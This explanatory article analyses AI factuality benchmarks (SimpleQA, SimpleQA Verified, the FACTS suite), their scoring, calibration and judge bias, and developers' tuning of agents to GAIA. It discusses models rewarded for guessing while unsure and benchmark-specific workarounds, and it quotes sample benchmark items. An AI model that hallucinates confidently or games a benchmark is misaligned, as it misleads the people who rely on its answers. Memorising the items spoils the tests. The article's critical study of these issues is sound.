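The judge is a ChatGPT model with a long prompt that contains the rules, some graded examples, the question, the key and the response. It outputs the grade as a single letter. Much of the prompt deals with borderline cases. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the bare answer "Malia" is incorrect, but a response that gives Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. A number must match the key to its last significant figure. With a key of 120k, 115k is correct and 113k is incorrect,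 while "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. This was an informal check, and the questions were written to be easy to grade.

### The F-score and the value of a guess

Three grades do not produce a ranking by themselves. Suppose a model gets c questions right and i wrong out of N, and declines the rest. Its accuracy is c/N, which treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike. The share of its attempts that are correct, c/(c + i), ignores refusals, so a model could score 100% by answering one easy question. SimpleQA's headline number, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which always lies closer to the lower one:

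F = 2 / (N/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c / (c + i + N)

Now suppose the model attempts one more question, with a probability p of getting it right. The denominator grows by 1 whatever happens, and the numerator grows by 2p on average. The expected F-score rises if

(2c + 2p) / (c + i + N + 1) > 2c / (c + i + N)

Multiplying out and cancelling gives p > c/(c + i + N), where the right-hand side equals F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.6 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being correct. Wei and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a guess with better than even odds always helps, which follows from this one because F/2 is never more than one half.

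In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 550 right. Model B gets 500 right and 200 wrong, and declines to answer 300. The last row shows B's results if it guesses on those 300 and gets 35% of them right. The last two columns use a different scoring rule, which deducts a penalty for each wrong answer and divides the total by 1,000.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
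|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 550 | 450 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Model B | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.588 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Model B, guessing | 605 | 395 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.21 | −0.58 |

B has a higher F-score than A despite fewer right answers, so the F-score gives some credit for caution. But B can still raise its score by guessing, because its guesses would be right 35% of the time, above its threshold of about 29%. Guessing would also nearly double its wrong answers, from 200 to 395. If only 25% of the guesses were right, guessing would lower B's F-score to 0.575.

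Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole with the penalty rule, though this requires choosing a penalty. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct. The best model they tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right on 47% of its attempts.

### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, pointed out the F-score's weakness to SimpleQA's makers. A year later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued much more broadly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks reward them.

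The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has little to learn from if the text mentions someone's birthday only once. Kalai and colleagues show that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of true and false statements. They use this to derive a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

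Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. With this scoring, a model that guesses when unsure will rank above one that has the same knowledge but refuses. Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for a refusal.

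OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks first on F-score, with about 30% against 24%, so this criticism applies less to SimpleQA's own metric than to plain accuracy.

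The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

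School exams such as the American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would also tell the model the threshold, so it can decide when to answer. They would apply the rule to mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few specialist hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

The choice of penalty can decide the ranking. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, and GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. With a penalty of 1, they would score −14.5 and −22.6 points, so Haiku would rank above a model that answered seven times as many questions correctly. A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that these models weren't told about a penalty, and that a model that knew the threshold could adapt to it. But the score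 would then depend partly on how well a model follows an instruction about confidence. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies by use, and that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, has moved in the opposite direction. Since August 2026 it has told models on SimpleQA Verified that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and it reports plain accuracy. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. When refusal rates differ that much, accuracy scores are a poor guide to which model has memorised more. With the instruction, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested. This method is better for measuring parametric knowledge,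 but it discards information about whether a model declines when it is unsure, which matters to someone who will act on an answer without checking it.

Grading each response as right, wrong or declined is also crude. A date that is one day off counts the same as an invented person, and there is no category for a useful partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but think three categories are still better than two.

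The claim that scoring rules cause models to hallucinate is the least secure part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules favour guessing, but they do not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often it hallucinates. The refusal rates that Epoch AI found also suggest that leaderboards are only part of the explanation, since Anthropic and Google faced the same benchmarks and released models that behave very differently.

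### How SimpleQA measures calibration

Telling a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident is useful only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. A calibrated model may still know little. One that gets 10% of questions right and always reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

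Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. In the first, they asked each model for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the accuracy of each group. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it, so all the models were overconfident. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

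The second method uses a model's repeated answers instead of its reports about itself. Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times and took its most common answer. Answers that a model gives 80 times out of 100 should be right about 80% of the time. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The team counted answers as the same only if the text matched, so "23 October 2018" and "October 23, 2018" would count as different, which could make a model look less consistent than it is.

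The same model can therefore look overconfident by one method and well calibrated by the other. How often o1-preview gave an answer predicted that answer's accuracy better than the model's own confidence estimates did, but measuring this frequency requires asking every question 100 times.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini both answered between 8% and 9% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini declined to answer 0.9% of them and o1-mini 28.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini's long reasoning before it answers may help it recognise what it does not know. It still got 63.4% of the questions wrong.

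### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified after finding many repetitive questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about when a town in Colombia was founded. The researchers suspect that the people paid to write the questions had an incentive to produce many similar ones.

This table follows their steps in order, with the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions left after each one:

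| Step | Questions left | F-score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
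| Resolve or remove conflicts between sources, for answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numerical questions whose sources differ by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team found questions with similar meanings using a model that turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related meanings. To find similar wording, they compared shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and checked the matches by hand. Balancing mostly affected dates, which fell from 33% to 22% of the answers. The second-largest cut removed 809 questions to respect publishers who had told Google, OpenAI or Anthropic not to use their pages for certain purposes.

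Haas and colleagues checked the answer key against the original sources and against answers from several models that could search the web, and corrected it where they could. Of the 1,218 questions that reached this stage, they removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is four times OpenAI's estimate for the full benchmark, but the figures are not directly comparable. In earlier steps, when choosing between similar questions, the team had preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Good models will usually be marked wrong on a question with a faulty key, so this preference would have raised the share of faulty questions. OpenAI's original rule, that at least one model had to fail, probably had a similar but weaker effect.

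Haas and colleagues also revised the judge's prompt. To find its weak points, they had the judge grade each response ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some of these gave the right answer with extra information, so under the new prompt the judge grades only the part that answers the question. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect.

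Each numeric answer key now includes an acceptable range. Small counts still have to match exactly, but medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the key is 8,282, so 8,333 is now correct because it falls within 1%. The rule produces some odd results, such as accepting any answer within about 105,000 of the true figure when a question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018.

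Allowing ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points on the same questions. This is more than cleaning the numerical questions contributed, and about as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

Cleaning made the test easier, so the team then removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly. As a result, scores on the two versions are similar on average. Three models did significantly worse on the new version: GPT-4o by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick hard questions, and the two Claude models are successors to another of the three, so the selection may have lowered their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a successor to one of the three, gained half a point. It also led on the original SimpleQA, so Google's choices did not create its lead.

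Scores on the new version are also less precise because it has fewer questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, twice that of the original.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

These were the results for a selection of models in 2025, all without tools. Each figure is a percentage:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
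| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4 did answer, it was right 54% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone choosing between such models needs all three grades, because the F-score alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly.

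Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score of 55.6 was the highest when Google released the benchmark, but it has since been surpassed. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rise of 17.6 points is far too large to be chance. Models were still getting much better at recalling obscure facts, but accuracy does not measure whether they had also got better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Scores that Epoch AI has published since August 2026 are not comparable with these, because Epoch AI tells models to guess, so they attempt questions they would otherwise refuse.

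A model that recalls a fact in a short answer may still get it wrong in a long one. Wei and colleagues left open whether this happens, and Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested it in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models the same factual questions both separately and as parts of a more complex request, using 600 queries in all. The answers often didn't match. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the response a fact came, and right or wrong answers tended to come in runs. A high SimpleQA score therefore shows that a model can retrieve facts under favourable conditions, but it will tend to overstate the model's reliability in longer writing.

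### The same questions with a search engine

When a model has no search engine, a question about when a small Colombian town was founded tests whether it retained a fact that may have appeared only a few times in its training text. With a search engine, the model only has to find the right page and copy the date. SimpleQA's question writers had to supply a page containing the answer to each question, and most questions have one on Wikipedia. Models had failed to answer the questions from memory, but that doesn't make the answers hard to look up.

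This explains why the best model without tools scores 55.3% on SimpleQA Verified, while models with tools get near-perfect scores. OpenAI also reported in September 2025 that some models scored almost 100% on the original SimpleQA. Those models had almost certainly used search, since the best closed-book F-score at the time was about 55%.

The near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified are partly a result of how Google built it. The team used models with search to find questionable answers in the key, then corrected or removed many of the questions involved, so web search and the key mostly agree on the questions that remain. This is a good way to clean a test of memory, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of how well an agent searches, because the questions that might have caused trouble are gone.

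On the original SimpleQA, faults in the answer key also limit a search agent's score. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, an agent that always finds the best available answer may still lose one or two percentage points, and an agent that scores higher may have relied on the same mistaken page as the question's writer. A difference between 95% and 97% could come entirely from such questions.

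Agents that can search still have an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search can fail to produce a clear answer, and if a refusal scores zero, the agent does better by guessing.

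## FACTS: factual accuracy in four settings

SimpleQA covers only one way people get facts from a language model. They also ask models to summarise a contract, search the web or identify something in a photograph. In December 2024, Google released FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on documents. A year later it added tests of memory, web search and images, and combined all four into the FACTS suite.

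### Answering from one document

Each FACTS Grounding item consists of a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one item, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how these robots work and what they mean for current window washers. A good response needs at least several sentences, and every fact in it has to come from the document. The model should leave out anything else it knows about window cleaning, even if the document contradicts it.

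Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that contractors wrote the items and the research team checked them by hand. The documents come from the web and average 2,500 tokens, with the longest at 32,000 tokens, or about 20,000 words. Medicine and law account for just over half of the items, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The team left out requests that needed mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a wrong answer would more likely come from poor use of the document. The finished test has 1,719 items, 860 public and 859 private.

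Models may well have seen some of the documents in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and the test rewards staying within the document. Their argument is reasonable, since a model that remembers a document can still add claims that are not in it.

### Two checks and three judges

A response has to pass two checks, the first of which is whether it answers the request. Without this check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but it gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

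The second check is whether the document supports every claim in the response. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. Greetings and similar remarks need no support.

In the first version, three judge models carried out both checks: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A response failed the first check only if all three judges rejected it. For the second check, each judge produced a percentage of accurate responses, and the final score was the average of the three. On the public items, the judges' scores for the same Gemini 1.5 Pro responses differed by up to nearly 14 points: 87.4% from Gemini, 81.4% from Claude and 73.8% from GPT-4o.

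Jacovi and colleagues used several models as judges because models tend to favour their own responses. They found that models rated their own output 3.23% higher on average than other models' output. On the public items, the Claude judge ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while the Gemini judge ranked it third and the GPT-4o judge ranked it fourth. But the Claude judge ranked it third on the private items, so chance may have contributed to its first place on the public ones.

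The panel had one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and averaging their scores cuts the effect of one biased judge to a third. Averaging does not remove mistakes the judges share. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on about 400 responses. Of the responses people marked as inaccurate, GPT-4o accepted 32%, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%.

The first check was lenient too. On another 450 labelled responses, each judge appears to have missed more than 60% of those that failed to answer the request, and a response is rejected only if all three judges agree, which makes rejections rarer still. Disqualification lowered the models' average scores by less than three points, but it moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental at 83.6%.

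### What version 2 changed

Version 2, released with the suite in December 2025, uses the same documents and requests but replaces the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and gives them a revised prompt.

Cheng and colleagues chose these judges by comparing several models' verdicts with human labels on 320 responses. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's F-score on accurate responses and its F-score on inaccurate ones. Simple agreement would have been a poor guide because people had marked nearly four in five of the responses as accurate, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them most of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old prompt had the highest agreement, 81%, but the published figures imply that it caught only 15% of the inaccurate responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and GPT-5 caught 68%.

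The new judges also rejected many responses that people considered accurate: 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27% for GPT-5. If those rates held for every model, one whose responses were all fully supported would score only about 78%. The best score at launch was 74.2%, so the room for improvement may be much smaller than the gap to 100%. The limit could be higher, because a very clear response may be easier to judge correctly.

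Scores from the two versions are not comparable. On the same requests, the best model in December 2025 scored nine points lower than the best model a year earlier, most likely because the judges had become stricter.

### Parametric: questions from memory

FACTS Parametric is a closed-book test similar to SimpleQA, with 2,104 questions, half of them public. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Google started with questions that reflect what many users want to know, then kept those on the least common topics. Some questions are worded like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown".

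The team filtered the questions in four steps:

1. Language models removed questions that lacked a single, short and stable answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each remaining question using web search. The team kept the question if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer.
3. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tried to answer without tools. The team kept only the questions that all five got wrong.
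4. Three people checked each question and answer. They corrected faults where they could and discarded the other faulty questions.

This filter is stricter than SimpleQA's, which required only one of four models to fail. Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models to avoid selecting against the commercial models they planned to rank. But the third step counted an answer as wrong if it differed from Gemini's. If Gemini had made a mistake, the five models would usually disagree with it and the question would stay in the set, so the human checkers would have to catch the mistake.

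The metric is accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times, and the grades are averaged. It gives one of SimpleQA's three grades, or "unknown" when it cannot tell whether the response matches the answer key.

As on SimpleQA, plain accuracy rewards guessing. GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast both got about 16% of the questions right. GPT-5 mini declined to answer most of the others and was wrong on about 16%, while Grok 4 Fast was wrong on about 70%. Cheng and colleagues also publish refusal rates and F-scores, but only accuracy counts towards the suite score.

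### Search: the same search engine for every model

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, 890 public and 994 private, from four sources:

| Subset | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software took questions about obscure subjects from Wikipedia and replaced each subject's name with a description |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software chained together facts from the Google Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts |
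| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search would not answer |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that require several related Wikipedia pages |

One Wiki Two-Hop question asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug status to the drug with the DrugBank ID DB11978. The model has to identify the drug from its ID, then look up its regulatory history to find the answer, October.

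Three people checked every question. The team kept a question only if all three agreed that its answer was correct, was the only possible one, and was unlikely to change within five years. The team then removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. For Hard Tail and Wiki Multi-Doc, it also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. The metric is again accuracy, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

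Every model uses the same search tool, the Brave Search API, and receives the same description of it. On GAIA, by contrast, an agent may score higher because its developer paid for a better search engine. Score differences on FACTS Search come mainly from how well a model decides what to search for, reads the results and recognises when it has enough information. More searching did not guarantee a better score. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and scored 67.3%.

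FACTS Search gives every model the same search tool, which leaves out much of what determines how well a finished product searches. Companies build assistants with their own search engines, page readers and instructions, and a model trained with one search tool may do worse with another. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, a news report on the launch, says its staff found GPT-5.1 with Thinking to be the best model for complex searches. On FACTS Search, GPT-5.1 ranked fourteenth out of 15, with 62.4%. The staff's informal impression need not conflict with this score, because they may have used a different search tool and reasoning setting.

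The test also does not cover long research tasks. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists a separate benchmark for those, DeepSearchQA, which has 900 tasks. In each task, an agent must find every item on a list, and each step depends on the one before.

### Multimodal: questions about images

FACTS Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images, 711 public and 811 private. Google collected them from various sources to resemble real users' questions and kept those with objective answers. The tasks include reading charts, recognising objects and describing scenes. Many questions also require knowledge that is not in the image, such as the year a locomotive entered service.

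For each question, human annotators listed relevant facts and marked some as essential. A judge model then gives two verdicts on each response. Coverage means that the response includes the essential facts, and No-Contradiction means that nothing in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. The metric is accuracy, the share of responses that pass both.

In one example, the user asked for a detailed description of a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow to spell "hi". The response included all four essential facts, but it failed because it said the artist's name was in white text in the corner of the mural, when the name is in black text below it.

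A long response has more room for both essential facts and mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Coverage more often than GPT-5 (67.7% to 59.9%) but passed No-Contradiction less often (58.8% to 64.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy score was 46.9% and GPT-5's was 44.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

These were among the highest scores, but the judge's mistakes make them hard to interpret. When the judge reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed only 63% of the time. It also accepted only 64% of the responses that people thought covered the essential facts, even though Cheng and colleagues set the threshold for this comparison at half the facts. Some good responses must therefore fail, which explains part of the gap between 47% and 100%.

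### One score from four parts

The FACTS Score is the plain average of the accuracy scores on the four parts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is

(69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 = 68.8

Each part counts for a quarter, however many questions it has. This table shows a selection of the December 2025 launch results, in percent:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
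| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

All 15 models scored below 70%, which VentureBeat reported under the headline *The 70% factuality ceiling*. This does not mean that the best model gets three in ten ordinary factual questions wrong, because the team selected hard questions for Parametric and Search, and the judges reject some good responses in Grounding and Multimodal.

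Gemini 3 Pro's lead is too large to be due to chance. The 0.3-point difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could be due to chance, because the margins of error for the four parts imply a margin of about 1.2 points on each model's average.

The average can also rise while the score on one part falls. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. The announcement's text does not mention that the score on Grounding fell from 74.2% to 69.0%.

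GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same FACTS Score but very different strengths. GPT-4.1 is about 21 points better at answering from memory, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is about 24 points better at answering from a document. Suppose a law firm wants an assistant that will spend 80% of its time on documents and 20% on web searches. With those weights, the two models score:

- GPT-4.1: 0.8 × 45.6 + 0.2 × 64.6 = 49.4
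- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8 × 69.9 + 0.2 × 60.0 = 67.9

A company that makes a trivia app might give memory 80% of the weight and search 20%. GPT-4.1 would then score 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would score 36.6. Either company could lose more than 17 points by picking the wrong model, but a buyer who read only the average would think the choice made no difference.

Memory matters less to a buyer whose assistant can always search. If the Parametric score is left out of the average, GPT-5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus rises from sixth place to fourth, and GPT-5 mini from twelfth to sixth. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four parts separately and offer the average as a convenience.

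### The Kaggle ranking in 2026

Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, hosts the leaderboard and adds new models. On 25 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with a FACTS Score of 67.71%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. It also led Search with 85.56% and Parametric with 78.93%. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.17%, close to the estimated limit of 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.86%.

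Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the new leader, scored about a point lower overall than Gemini 3 Pro had at launch, so Kaggle had presumably removed the older model or changed its score. Google's models had continued to improve at search and recall, with the new model beating Gemini 3 Pro on Search and Parametric. But for its average to be 67.71%, its Grounding and Multimodal scores must add up to about 106, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it did worse on at least one of those two parts.

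One day later, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on Parametric with 63.21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview second. This conflicts with the previous day's 78.93% and may be an error in the newsletter. The overall leader and its score were unchanged. These standings include no model released since March 2026.

### Does the test favour Google's models?

Google wrote the FACTS tests, owns the site that runs them, supplies most of the judges and has the leading model. This gives outsiders good reason to examine the safeguards, though it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

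Using several judges protects only part of the suite from favouritism. Grounding now has one judge from Google and one from OpenAI, but none from Anthropic or xAI. If a judge favours models from its own family by about three points, this would add roughly 1.6 points to a Google or OpenAI model's Grounding score and 0.4 to its FACTS Score. Parametric and Search each use a single Gemini judge, though favouritism has less room to affect the results because these judges compare short answers with a key. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and found the same ranking. They report no such comparison for Search.

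Even a three-point bonus on every part would not explain Gemini 3 Pro's seven-point lead over GPT-5, though it could easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro also finished ahead.

The choice of questions could also introduce bias, though in Search it probably worked against Google. The team removed questions that various Gemini models had answered correctly, which would tend to lower the scores of those models and closely related ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on Search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came thirteenth out of 15. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports another somewhat reassuring result: a rival's model leads Humanity's First Exam, a newer Google DeepMind test of how consistently models answer easy questions.

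Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests itself, so developers cannot choose their best run or report a score they did not achieve. But Kaggle is not independent of the test's makers. Aaron and Risdal, who wrote *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, are a Kaggle engineer and Kaggle's product lead, and each also co-wrote one of the two FACTS papers. Google employees collected the private questions, which are hidden from other companies. There is no evidence that Google has trained its models on them, but outsiders cannot check.

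The private questions also determine only about half of each score, because Kaggle averages the public and private results. If a developer trained a model on the public questions and raised its accuracy on them by 20 points, its overall accuracy would rise by about 10. Publishing the two results separately would make such training easier to spot. Jacovi and colleagues did so for the first version of Grounding, but Cheng and colleagues give only combined scores for the suite. A gap between the two results would not prove that a model had been trained on the public questions. In the first Grounding results, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77.5% on the public items and 70.9% on the private ones, although Google had only just released the public items.

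## How developers tune agents to a leaderboard

Kaggle runs the FACTS tests itself, so a company can raise its score only by changing its model. GAIA accepts a file of answers from any agent, so developers can also change the scaffold, and they can test each change on the public questions as often as they like. Several have published their code or described their methods, so readers can examine whether the changes would be useful outside GAIA.

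### One round of tuning

Open Deep Research is a useful example because its code is public. It is Hugging Face's open version of Deep Research, an agent OpenAI released in February 2025 that searches the web and summarises what it finds. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes how a Hugging Face team spent the 24 hours after the release building it. A manager writes its actions as short Python programs, and a search agent browses the web for the manager.

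A round of tuning starts with a run on GAIA's validation set. Hugging Face's script for its Open Deep Research agent, *run gaia*, saves the agent's answer to each question next to the correct one, along with the agent's steps and any errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that running this agent on the set's 165 public questions cost $360 with GPT-5 and $1,686 with Claude Opus 4.

The developer then reads the failures. *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* (Sashank, 2025) describes how annotators at Atla, which sells tools for testing agents, did this for Open Deep Research. They used Level 1 questions without images or other media, and the agent got about 40% of them wrong. It mainly failed by skipping actions, such as scrolling down to the relevant part of a page, or by reasoning badly about what a page contained. Annotators usually agreed on the exact step after which a run could no longer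 succeed, so a developer can locate the problem fairly reliably. When people could correct the agent during a run, its success rate rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, but corrections from two language models made almost no difference.

Next, the developer adds a fix. Suppose the agent missed an answer at the bottom of a museum's web page. The developer could tell it to read every page to the end before giving up, which would help with all kinds of research. Or the developer could tell it that this museum lists its donors at the bottom of the page. That hint is a benchmark-specific workaround, which raises the score on one test but does not help on comparable tasks elsewhere. Either fix lets the agent answer the same additional question on the validation set, so nobody can tell from the score which kind of fix the developer made.

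The developer reruns the questions and keeps the fix if the score goes up, but scores also vary by chance between runs. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving each question in a quarter of the public set, and its results on the rest never change. The difference between two runs' scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. A fix that does nothing has roughly a one-in-six chance of appearing to raise the score by at least that much, and a developer who keeps every fix that appears to raise the score at all will keep nearly half of the useless ones.

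After enough rounds, the developer submits the agent's answers to the private questions, receives a score and can start again.

### Formatting answers for the scorer

GAIA's scoring program would reject "17 thousand" if the answer key had 17000, so many agents end with a step that reformats the answer. In Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, a model reads the record of the finished run and rewrites the final answer, using instructions that closely follow GAIA's own format rules. The code credits Microsoft's AutoGen team and links to a version of AutoGen with "gaia" in its name, so the step seems to have come from an earlier GAIA agent.

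GAIA's organisers advise developers to use their prompt, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. The final step also lets the model review the evidence again, which may correct real mistakes. But some of the rules, such as leaving out units, suit the scorer better than a user, who will want to know the currency when asking what a flight costs.

One hobbyist's agent on Hugging Face has a prompt that begins "You are a GAIA benchmark AI assistant" and includes an instruction never to give explanations, although a user might need one to check the answer.

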